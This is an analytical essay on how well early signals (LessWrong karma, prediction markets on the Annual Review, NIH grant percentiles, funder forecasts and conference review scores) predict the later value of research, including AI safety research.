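Readers can give a post a normal or a strong vote, up or down. According to a voting guide by jimrandomh and others, a normal vote is worth one point from a new user and two from a user with 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth one point from a new user, six at 1,000 karma, nine at 10,000 and at most 16. Twelve strong upvotes from users with 10,000 karma can therefore take a post past 100, a score that only 364 posts from 2024 had reached by late 2025.

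The Annual Review is slower and more deliberate. LessWrong compares it to peer review and wants it to show which posts still seem valuable after the initial hype has faded and flaws have had time to surface. According to *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (Raemon, 2024), voters first spend two weeks nominating posts, and those with at least two positive votes go forward. Users then spend four weeks writing reviews, and any post with at least one written review enters a final two-week vote.

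A vote of 1 means the post was good, 4 that it was quite important, and 9 that it was a crucial piece of intellectual progress. A vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 points, so a 4 uses 10 points and a 9 uses 45. Each voter has 500 points, enough for eleven votes of 9. LessWrong then multiplies each vote by the value of that person's strong vote, which is 8 or 9 for most long-standing users, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.

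*Voting results for the 2024 review* reports that users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, nominated 671 and reviewed 196 favourably enough to keep them in contention. The top 50 of those get a permanent place on the site. Only 363 people voted, and 135 of them cast six or more votes. Because 94 people wrote all the reviews, whether a specialised post advances can depend on one interested person having time to review it. The announcement singles out Vanessa Kosoy, who often reviewed posts on subjects that other reviewers neglected.

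The Review is better at finding posts that people still value than at exposing popular mistakes. In the comments on *Are we full of bullshit?*, which launched the 2024 Review, one user proposed an "anti-review" of posts that readers loved at first but that later proved false or confused. Another replied that one could look for posts with high karma and poor Review results. But that list would mix refuted posts with posts that nobody reviewed. Critics also have a reason not to write reviews, because even a hostile review can help a post reach the final vote.

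### Karma compared with later votes

The most direct comparison comes from the first Review, which covered posts from 2018. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote, and 59 of the 430 eligible users voted on 75 posts. A LessWrong user calculated a correlation of 0.355 between the posts' karma and their vote totals. Leaving out one post, which voters had marked down heavily because of its author, raised the correlation to 0.425. The Review had hidden authors' names, but regular readers could presumably recognise the post. Using each post's rank in the vote instead of its total gave a correlation of 0.46.

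With so few posts, the 95 percent intervals are wide, at about 0.14 to 0.54 for the first figure and 0.22 to 0.60 for the second. A correlation of 0.42 is useful, but many posts can still do better or worse in the Review than their karma suggests. At that correlation, if both measures were normally distributed, a post with above-median karma would have about a 64 percent chance of an above-median Review result.

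The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and much less clear above that. One explanation is that people upvote popular posts because they are popular, so the last hundred points of karma carry little information about quality. Another is that LessWrong changed its voting system in June 2018. Before then, every vote counted at the voter's full strength, so the same karma could reflect different levels of enthusiasm in March and in October. Few posts had very high karma, so a handful of odd results could also hide a real trend.

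The figures cover only nominated posts, a minority of the roughly 1,500 posts from 2018. Including the rest would probably raise the correlation, since most of them presumably had little karma and would have received few Review votes. The Thorndike correction for range restriction is poorly suited here because karma is so skewed that nominated posts could easily have a wider spread of scores than posts in general. The formula would then lower the correlation.

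*Karma Police* made a similar comparison for the Effective Altruism Forum, which covers AI safety alongside causes such as global health. In the forum's Decade Review, users scored its older posts from −9 to 9. The paper compared the top 150 posts in that vote with the 371 posts that had the most karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and found a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings. Over half of the 150 posts were not on the karma list, and the analysis gave each of those a karma rank of 1,000.

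That choice largely determines the result. If the other posts' karma ranks were spread evenly between 1 and 371, about 97 percent of the variation in karma rank would come from whether a post was on the list. The correlation therefore mostly shows that posts near the top of the Decade Review were more likely to be among the 371. It shows very little about whether a post ranked 20th for karma does better in the review than one ranked 200th. The comparison also leaves out high-karma posts that did badly in the Decade Review, which are the clearest failures of early judgment.

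Another problem is that the analysis took place about six months after the Decade Review, so its karma figures include votes cast during and after the review they were supposed to predict. A proper test would use each post's karma a week or a month after publication.

One forum user compared the karma of eight early winners of the forum's writing prize with a researcher's estimates of their value in "quality-adjusted research papers". The correlation was about 0.4, with a p-value of 0.3. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, which is too wide to count this as a third result near 0.4. The comparison also included only prize winners and relied on one person's estimates.

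None of these comparisons separates AI safety research from other writing, and the full results of the 2023 Review suggest that the distinction matters. Judging by the titles, a little over half of the top fifty posts concern AI. The winner, "AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion", is a technical paper that helped start the AI control research agenda. But "Guide to rationalist interior decorating" came 27th, while "Towards Monosemanticity", Anthropic's influential interpretability paper, came 74th. A paper showing that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure came second to last.

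Voters may have had good reasons for these choices. Some people will already have read a paper elsewhere and feel that the forum post adds little, and a post can be very useful to LessWrong's readers without being research. Technical work also has fewer qualified judges. One user complained that many AI posts were too technical for them to cast an informed vote. A commenter on *2019 review voting results* was surprised that "Thoughts on Human Models" ranked so low, and considered it one of the five or so most important LessWrong posts of the previous five years for people working on AI safety. Review results are therefore a noisier measure of importance for technical papers than for essays, and correlations calculated across all posts may overstate how well karma predicts which research matters.

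Karma itself may also favour some kinds of work. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum have pointed out that posts attract more votes if they are easy to understand, well written, by a famous author or about the community itself. A critic replied that accessible writing also has more influence, because more people can act on it. That is a fair point about posts that try to persuade, but it applies less to a theorem or a negative result that only twenty researchers need to understand.

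### Betting on the Review

When a LessWrong post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on Manifold, where people bet a play currency called mana on whether the post will make the top 50 in the Review. Buying "yes" pushes the price up and buying "no" pushes it down, so the price serves as the traders' estimate of the probability. Each market opens at 14 percent because 364 posts from 2024 had reached 100 karma, and 50 places divided among 364 posts gives 13.7 percent. That opening price is slightly too high if any posts with less karma win places.

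Karma's apparent accuracy depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose that 40 of the 50 winners had at least 100 karma. Using that threshold alone to pick winners from all 4,826 posts would then give an AUC of about 0.87, which is excellent. But most of those posts had few readers and were never serious contenders. The markets address the harder problem of predicting which of the 364 well-liked posts will last.

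One regular bettor explained before the 2024 Review how to profit from the opening price. Many posts get high karma for reasons unrelated to lasting value, and the bettor confidently bet against them. Examples included a fundraiser for LessWrong's parent organisation, the announcement of a website that monitors AI companies, an April Fools' joke about redirecting asteroids and an obituary notice for the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Two were closer to research: a funder's list of technical safety directions it wanted to support, and a list of 45 project ideas in interpretability. The bettor thought both were useful to the right people but unlikely to win votes a year later. If someone had completed one of the interpretability projects, the list might still have been valuable, but readers would probably have credited the resulting paper.

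Nobody had traded in many of these markets. The bot creates them automatically, each one pays very little, and a bettor's mana stays locked up until the Review ends. Even when people could convert mana into dollars, being right about a post was worth about ten cents. A price of exactly 14 percent is therefore often just the bot's default. Where someone has traded, it may be only one person. On the market for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a single trader moved the price to 24 percent, with just 10 mana traded. (The previous year's edition had come 46th in its own Review.)

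The busiest markets are also small. Among the resolved LessWrong markets with the most trading volume on Accrue, most had about ten traders. Their last prices included 93 percent for Joe Carlsmith's "On green" and 11 percent for a post on self-other overlap, a proposed method for making AI systems less deceptive. Two markets from the previous year can be checked against the published ranking. The AI control paper was priced at 95 percent and ranked first. A post about a prion disease in deer was priced at 44 percent, with 20 traders, and does not appear among the posts in the final vote.

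A broader test comes from *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, which includes 366 resolved markets on the Annual Review. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). It then compares this with the score from always predicting the base rate:

skill = 1 − Brier score ÷ (base rate × (1 − base rate)).

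A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and someone who always predicts the base rate, which in this sample was the 18 percent of posts that made the top fifty, has a skill of 0. The markets' skill was 0.117 three days after opening, 0.212 halfway through and 0.440 three days before the end.

Leaving every price at 14 percent would have given a skill of about −0.01, so even the early traders added some information. Skill can't exceed the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so the early prices had a correlation of at least 0.34 with making the top fifty. This is respectable for a judgment made when a post is new, particularly since every post in the sample already had 100 karma. However, traders could also see how quickly a post reached 100 karma, and one that took a few hours was probably more likely to make the top fifty than one that took a month. The analysis doesn't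 measure how much traders knew beyond that.

The Review markets' late skill of 0.440 is less impressive as a forecast because by then traders could read the written reviews and see early voting results. *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review*, for example, published an interim top fifty before the final vote. Even with this information, the Review markets scored well below the 0.637 of markets on AI in general.

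A serious problem with these figures is that the analysis kept only markets that eventually had at least three traders and lasted at least a week, and nobody could have known either fact when the early prices were set. A commenter pointed this out, and the analyst agreed, found the problem surprisingly hard to fix and decided to withdraw the post. Removing thinly traded markets probably makes the early prices look better than they were, because it leaves out many that never moved from 14 percent. The analysis also pools markets from different years, so it doesn't show how well calibrated those on the 2024 Review were when they resolved in February 2026.

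*Karma Police* proposed using such forecasts to rank posts and rated the idea 9 out of 10 for closeness to an ideal ranking. The early skill score is a reason to expect less, because a ranking is most useful while a post is new, when prices contain the least information. Even accurate forecasts would only predict the vote, so they would reproduce any mistakes the voters make.

### Shared voters and herding

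Karma and Review votes come from the same community, so shared taste alone could produce a correlation near 0.4. If each measure correlated 0.65 with what the community likes and the two were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate 0.42 with each other, close to the 2018 figure. This would be true even if the community's tastes had nothing to do with which research matters. The correlations near 0.4 are therefore better evidence that the community's tastes last than that its early votes identify important work.

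The people who vote in the Review overlap considerably with those whose votes determine a post's karma. Everyone who voted in the first Review had at least 1,000 karma, so their votes were among those that count most towards a post's karma. Less active users could vote in later Reviews, but only if they had an account before the year under review began. Raemon explains that the nominations page used to show voters the posts they had voted on, and now also shows those they read or commented on. This saves time, but it favours posts that people noticed when the posts were new. High karma adds to this advantage by bringing in more readers.

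Herding, in which people vote partly because others have, could strengthen this effect. High-quality posts attract upvotes even without herding, so measuring it requires an experiment. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran one on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months, so that quality could not explain differences in later votes. A fake positive rating made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised the final score by 25 percent on average. Fake negative ratings had no such lasting effect because other users corrected them.

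An increase of 25 percent would take a LessWrong post from 80 karma to 100, enough to open a market. However, the effect was measured on news site comments, where it varied by topic, and it may not hold for research posts. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, concludes more generally that ratings are path-dependent, meaning that a score depends partly on who votes first.

An earlier experiment, published by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in 2006, shows how much seeing other people's choices can affect what becomes popular. Participants listened to songs by unknown bands and chose which to download. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were divided into separate "worlds" with the same songs, and could see how often people in their own world had downloaded each one. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among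 the people who chose independently. Haldar recounts in *The difference between a herd and a crowd* that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost anything else could happen. If the same is true of research posts, very low karma is a fairly reliable bad sign, but the order of the posts in the middle depends a lot on luck.

In *LW anchoring experiment*, a small experiment on LessWrong in 2012, Gwern used a second account to leave an early comment on new posts. A coin toss decided whether each comment began "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a generic reason, and Gwern recorded each post's karma a month later. The eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. Without one very popular post, the positive-comment average falls to 33. The p-value was 0.11 with that post and 0.20 without it, so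 the results are compatible with a large effect or none.

Herding can raise or lower the correlation between a post's karma and its votes in the Review. If lucky early votes raise a post's karma but have no effect a year later, they add noise and lower the correlation. They raise it only if the extra karma brings in readers who later remember the post and vote for it. LessWrong could measure this by giving randomly chosen posts a few extra days on the front page and checking whether they do better in the next Review.

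## Grant decisions and what came of the grants

A grant panel often decides whether research happens at all, while forum votes affect how many people read research that already exists. A panel's mistakes therefore do more harm and are harder to find afterwards. Much of the evidence on grant panels comes from the NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, which has scored applications in much the same way for decades.

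### From reviewers' scores to a percentile

The standard NIH grant, the R01, pays for a single project for up to five years. Panels of scientists known as study sections, each covering one field, review the applications. Three members read each application closely and score its significance, investigator, innovation, approach and research environment, as well as its overall impact, from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor).

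According to Lindner and Nakamura, the panel then averages the three reviewers' preliminary scores and usually discusses only the better half of the applications. After each discussion, every eligible member scores the application's overall impact. The NIH converts the average of those scores into a percentile, which is the percentage of the panel's applications that scored at least as well, so a lower percentile is better.

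The NIH's institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, then decide what to fund. In 2007 and 2008 they considered 39,337 new R01 applications that the NIH's review centre had handled, and funded 17.4 percent. They funded about 95 percent of applications in the best ten percentiles, 57 percent of those between the 15th and 20th, and 3 percent of those between the 35th and 40th. About 15 percent of the awards went to applications that would not have been funded if the institutes had strictly followed the ranking.

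### Two analyses of the same grants

*Does peer review choose the best science?*, from Science in the Classroom, discusses a study by Li and Agha (2015) of 137,215 R01 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations of those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, so that the grants would be similar in age and field. They controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage, institution, gender and ethnicity.

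A standard deviation of the percentile score was about 10 points. With all the controls in place, a score worse by that amount went with these differences:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Publications | −7.3% |
| Citations | −14.8% |
| Papers among the most-cited 5% | −16.0% |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | −19.1% |
| Papers among the most-cited 0.1% | −22.1% |
| Patents | −14% |

Without controls for the applicant, the difference in citations was 19.6 percent. So about a quarter of the panels' apparent skill could have come from reading the applicant's CV. The rest presumably came from reading the proposal, though reputation and connections that don't show up in such data could still explain part of it.

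The panels were best at picking out exceptional work. A grant with a percentile near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1 percent than one near 10, enough to double the average. Between percentiles 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. The panels showed no ability to screen out work that few people later cited.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding today. Among the 102,740 grants in the same data with a percentile of 20 or better, they found that the percentile accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. It predicted above-median citations with an AUC of 0.54. Even among the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, 17 percent had produced no cited work.

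These results describe almost the same relationship, although they sound incompatible. The average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Li and Agha's 14.8 percent is therefore about 43 citations, or 0.075 of a standard deviation, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08. Fang and colleagues found a drop of 9.6 citations per percentile point. Over one standard deviation of the scores in their sample, about 5.6 points, that comes to 54 citations and a correlation of about 0.09. The difference in averages is easy to see across 100,000 grants, but it helps very little in predicting which of two grants will do better.

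Suppose a funder could afford only half of the grants in the top 20 percentiles. If it chose by percentile, it would fund about 53 percent of those that turned out to have above-median citations, compared with 50 percent if it chose at random. (The paper gives 58 percent, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures: the more-cited half had an average percentile of 9.24 and the less-cited half 9.94.)

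Fang and colleagues also conclude that percentiles between 3 and 20 do not distinguish better grants from worse ones, since only grants with a score of 2 or better stood out from the rest. That conclusion is too strong, because it relies largely on comparing each percentile with its neighbours. With about 5,000 grants at each percentile, each comparison has a standard error of about 12 citations, so it would usually miss a steady decline of 9.6 citations per point. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* repeats the conclusion and cites the AUC of 0.54 as evidence, although that figure covers the whole range from 0 to 20.

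The same paper suggests that panels may agree on the top 2 percent because of the Matthew effect, in which established scientists get credit because they are established. Their fame would then bring them both good scores and citations. But once Li and Agha had controlled for publications, also controlling for career stage, past grants and institution barely changed their results, which is evidence against fame as the main explanation.

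Two earlier studies, each at a single NIH institute, found no correlation between percentiles and productivity. One covered just over 400 grants, and a sample that small would miss a correlation of 0.08 more often than not. The other covered 1,492 grants, which should usually be enough to detect a correlation of that size, so chance is a less convincing explanation for its result.

### The problem with studying only funded grants

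Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that runs the reviews, argue that studies like these cannot test the panels at all. One reason is range restriction, because 97 percent of funded applications had a percentile of 30 or better. Thorndike's correction would raise a correlation of 0.08 among funded grants to about 0.22 among all applicants. But the correction assumes a straight-line relationship, and Li and Agha found that the relationship is much steeper among the best-scored grants.

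Funded grants with poor scores are also unusual, because the institutes' staff picked them as the ones they thought deserved an exception. The NIH funded one in six applications between percentiles 25 and 30, and fewer than one in 32 between 35 and 40. The staff seem to have chosen well, since Li and Agha found that worse scores went with more citations among the 1 percent of funded grants with percentiles above 50. This selection makes the panels look less accurate than they are, because the weak applications that would have done badly were never funded.

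The institutes' treatment of these grants may have the opposite effect. The institutes cut the requested budget and duration more for applications with worse scores, and those awards took longer to arrive. A grant with less money and time will probably produce fewer papers even if the idea is just as good, which makes the panel look more accurate. The data on funded grants cannot show which distortion is larger.

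Li and Agha accept that they cannot directly assess whether the NIH rejects excellent applications. They think the NIH is unlikely to do so systematically, because funded grants with better scores tended to have better results. That reasoning holds for averages, but with a correlation of 0.08, or even 0.22, many excellent projects would still score below the funding line.

### How far panels agree

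Reviewers' weak ability to predict outcomes is less surprising given how little they agree with each other. Li and Agha, citing Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), write that disagreement about what counts as important research may make funding partly random.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, some were funded immediately and the others after revision. The reviewers therefore had to separate good applications from excellent ones, which is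 harder than spotting bad ones.

The team also tested whether discussion increases agreement. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Individual reviewers had an alpha of 0.08. After discussion, alpha was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between different panels, so discussion made each panel agree internally without bringing the panels closer together. An NIH percentile looks precise because it averages the scores of a whole committee, but those scores are not independent, since the members have all just heard the same three reviewers and the same discussion.

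A larger experiment gave similar results for reviewers working alone. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, had 412 scientists review 48 applications, with about 26 reviews per application. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' overall scores has a reliability of 0.2, and that it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability for one reviewer is about 0.08, compared with 0.18 to 0.29 at the Norwegian funders.

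The NIH eventually funded every application in the experiment, though half were early versions that it had turned down. Reliability falls as the range of quality narrows, even if reviewers' scores are close together. Of the four funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, Norway's Foundation Dam had the smallest disagreements between reviewers but also the lowest reliability, because its applications all received similar scores.

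Reliability also depends on what reviewers are rating. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count past papers and grants. They agreed much less about significance, the criterion closest to whether a project will matter. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 on significance would take 17 to 21 reviewers. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because reviewers who all count publications will agree with one another whether or not publications predict anything.

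Panels may find it easier to agree on what to reject. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application in 81 to 82 percent of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap comes from the method, which counted an application as fundable if it scored better than 2.0 (1 is best), so two reviewers who gave a weak application 3 and 5 counted as agreeing. The scores themselves differed more for the poorer applications.

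Choosing better-qualified reviewers does not seem to solve the problem. In the Norwegian data, specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about. Reviewers assigned to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6 percent less. Hesselberg and colleagues also cite a Cochrane review that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method works.

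### Novel proposals

A bias against unfamiliar ideas would be a worse problem than disagreement among reviewers, because averaging more reviewers' scores would not remove it. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise.

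Random assignment rules out the possibility that novel proposals scored lower because they happened to go to stricter reviewers, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong. Highly novel projects may fail more often, and reviewers who expect this are right to mark them down if the aim is to avoid failures. Otherwise, whether marking them down is a mistake depends on how valuable the successes are.

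Li and Agha's results are somewhat reassuring. NIH scores predicted the most-cited papers better than they predicted citations in general, and worse scores went with fewer top papers across nearly the whole range of funded grants. The second finding would be surprising if panels routinely gave the best ideas poor scores. But their data exclude novel proposals that panels rejected, and novel work can take longer to attract citations. The two studies are compatible if panels undervalue novelty but recognise enough other signs of quality to be right on average.

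### What winning a grant does

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off for AI safety programmes. Studies of research grants have already made this comparison to separate the effect of the money from the panel's judgment.

Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) used this method on a grant for young scientists from the Dutch research council. The council interviews and scores applicants, then ranks them by weighted average. It funds those above a hard threshold, according to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*. The Scientist's *Study* reports that applicants just below the threshold won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it. This was partly because they applied for less. *Inequality in science funding* (2018) reports that applicants who narrowly won grants from 2000 to 2008 were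 also 50 percent more likely to be professors by early 2018.

Even a panel that chose at random would therefore look skilled if it were judged by its grantees' later grants or professorships. The effect of winning a grant on the research itself is less clear. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the two groups published about the same number of papers over ten years. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for the narrow winners.

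Rejection may drive out the less able or determined, which could explain why the near-miss group later did better. The share still active a year later was about 11 percentage points lower in the near-miss group than among the narrow winners. To test this explanation, the researchers removed narrow winners who had published many papers but few highly cited ones, until both groups had shrunk equally. The near-miss group still did better. The researchers concluded that failure itself probably improves the work of those who persevere, though their regression estimates are only just statistically significant (p-values of 0.041 and 0.046).

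The scientists who left also matter to a funder. If they produced no highly cited papers, and 80 to 100 percent of the winners stayed active, the near-miss group's advantage falls from 21 percent to between 4 and 7 percent. Rejection may well strengthen some people, but on these figures it does little or nothing to increase the total amount of influential work.

Wang and colleagues also found that clear winners, whose scores were well above the line, did substantially better than the near-miss group. The clear winners must therefore have outperformed the narrow winners as well. Both groups of winners had grants, so funding status cannot explain the gap between them, which makes it some of the better evidence that scores predict the quality of later work.

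*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) followed 814 applicants who reached the final stage of competitions for early-career grants from the UK Medical Research Council. Half of them won. The study weighted the applicants so that winners and losers had similar ages, past publications, earlier funding and other measured characteristics. Winners later raised more research money, but the two groups did not differ significantly in publications or citations.

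This method can't fully separate the effect of the grant from the panel's judgment. If the panel had recognised promise that the applicants' records did not reveal, the winners should have done better even if the money had no effect. The small overall difference in citations suggests that the money helped little and that the panel saw little the records didn't show, unless harm from one hid a benefit from the other. Women who won received more citations than women who lost, while men showed no such gain. But the difference between these two results has a p-value of about 0.08, so it could be chance.

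Stavropoulou and Viney also cite an estimate that an NIH grant of about $1.7 million leads to only one additional publication over five years. Together, these studies suggest that papers and citations are more reliable than jobs or later grants for testing a panel's predictions, because winning a grant seems to affect papers and citations less. That may not hold in a young field where a grant is often the only way to work on a problem full time.

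### Drawing lots

If panels can recognise good applications but can hardly rank them, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers decide which applications are good enough and the funder chooses among those at random. Fang and colleagues propose a lottery among the top 20 percent of applications and note that the Health Research Council of New Zealand had already adopted one for its Explorer Grants. Forscher and colleagues also find the idea promising, and cite simulations in which a lottery speeds up discovery by funding projects that reviewers would have overlooked.

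The case for lotteries in these papers rests on simulations and the weakness of panel scores, not on trials. Weak scores can still be worth using. Suppose again that a funder can afford half of the applications in the top 20 percentiles. Choosing by percentile instead of by lot would improve the average percentile of the funded grants by about five points. By Fang and colleagues' own slope, that would mean 48 more citations per grant, or about 16 percent of the average. Their slope is not adjusted for the year of the award, and Li and Agha's adjusted estimate gives a gain of about 8 percent.

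A funder must weigh this against the time that reviewers spend on fine distinctions and any bias against novel work. It must also decide whether a few more citations mean better science. One compromise would be to fund the top 2 percent outright, where the scores are most informative, and draw lots among the rest.

Lotteries would also make it easier to test the judges. If the funder records every application's score before the draw, a follow-up can compare scores with results among winners chosen by chance rather than by staff. This is close to the test Lindner and Nakamura called for, although it would still exclude applications that failed the initial screening.

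### Funders of AI safety research

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants, many of them to individuals, for work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's long-term future. Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had become of its grants from November 2018 and April 2019 after at least two years. Sempere left out five grants because of a perceived conflict of interest and rated the other 23:

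| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

A $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, counted as more successful than expected because average views of his new videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. A $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow counted as meeting expectations because the centre survived and became financially independent.

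Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, but 11 of 23 grants is 48 percent, and those grants received 40 percent of the money. The true rate could be from 48 to 74 percent, depending on how many of the six grants with little information succeeded. Those six averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others. The ratings came from a brief search of Google and two forums. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants with no visible results, they turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

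Even if they were based on perfect information, these ratings could not show whether the fund ranks proposals well, because every project in the sample got a grant and Sempere had no scores to compare with the outcomes. Rejected applicants might have done as well as the grantees without funding, or might have done better than them if funded.

The rating scale is also a problem because it measures success relative to expectations. If the fund correctly expects one project to be excellent and another to be merely useful, both count as "as successful as expected", and the data do not show that the fund told them apart. A test of the fund's judgment would need to rate the projects' value on a common scale, preferably with raters who do not know what the fund expected.

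The fund's members voted independently on the 2019 applications before discussing them. If records of those votes survive, a follow-up could compare them with later ratings of both funded and rejected projects. One of the fund's grantmakers has since said that the fund commissioned some retrospective evaluations but was unhappy with the results, and that technical AI safety work should be among the areas to examine.

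Sempere did notice that grantees seemed to do much better if they had already done the kind of work they applied to do, so prior work is a possible predictor. This fits the evidence from MATS that past publication is the most useful single sign of future publication. Selecting on prior work would favour people who can afford to work unpaid until they have something to show.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a much larger funder of AI safety, has more systematic records. When its staff recommend a grant, they can attach predictions with probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed these predictions across all the causes Open Philanthropy supports, from AI to farm animal welfare. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them as true or false.

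The average Brier score was 0.217. About half of the predictions came true, and answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, so the forecasters' skill was about 0.13. That is close to the 0.117 for Manifold's markets on the LessWrong Review three days after opening, although the questions were very different. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, meaning that events happened about as often as forecast, but only five of the eight predictions made with more than 90 percent confidence came true. Eight is a small sample, but if each prediction had a 95 percent chance of coming true, three or more would fail less than 1 percent of the time.

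Prieto's main concern is low resolution, which means that the forecasters did not separate what would happen from what would not as sharply as they could have. The published counts imply an AUC of about 0.71, which is not directly comparable to the 0.54 for NIH percentiles. A grantmaker who knows that charities usually manage to hire an assistant and rarely transform an industry can predict both outcomes well without knowing which charity deserves the money.

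Staff also chose which questions to answer and usually scored their own predictions, so they could have favoured easy questions or interpreted doubtful cases generously. The choice of questions may explain why longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, and the scored ones may not be typical. Most forecasts took only seconds or minutes to make, and Prieto doubts that spending much longer on them would be worthwhile. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2024) similarly scored 198 resolved forecasts out of the 660 it had made about its grants from 2021 to 2023. It judged its score reasonable but concluded that its forecasting still needed a lot of work.

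In one forecast, Open Philanthropy gave a 75 percent chance that a trusted expert would consider the grantee's work "very good" after two years. Such forecasts would better test grantmakers' judgment of research if staff answered that same question for every research grant. The grants could then be ranked by probability, and an expert who had not seen the forecasts could later judge whether each grantee's work was very good.

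## Review scores of papers at conferences and journals

Conference reviewers have an easier task than grant panels because they can read the results of finished research. They still don't know what a paper will lead to, so their scores are early judgments too. Much technical AI safety research appears at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences that keep scores for thousands of papers a year.

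### How conferences score a paper

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS reviewed its 9,122 submissions in 2021. Authors removed their names, and nearly every paper had at least three reviewers. Each reviewer gave an overall score from 1 (trivial or wrong) to 10 (a seminal paper, in the top 5 percent of those accepted), and the threshold for acceptance was between 5 and 6. Authors had a week to reply, and reviewers then discussed the paper and could change their scores. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommended a decision, and more senior chairs adjusted the recommendations for consistency. The conference accepted 25.6 percent of submissions.

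ICLR works similarly, but its scale for 2026 had only six values (0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), according to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026). Authors withdrew 5,063 of the 18,789 rated papers before ICLR reached a decision. ICLR publishes the reviews of papers it rejects, which NeurIPS does only if the authors agree, so most of the larger follow-ups use ICLR's data.

The overall score combines judgments of soundness, clarity, originality and significance, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give them. A careful but minor paper and a flawed but original one can both get a 6. The same score can also mean different things in different fields. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers into 219 topics and found that a paper's topic helped to predict acceptance even after they accounted for score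 and year. The widest gap in acceptance they report between topics at the same score was eightfold, though most were much smaller.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. Reviewers in 2021 did not know the experiment was taking place.

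| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
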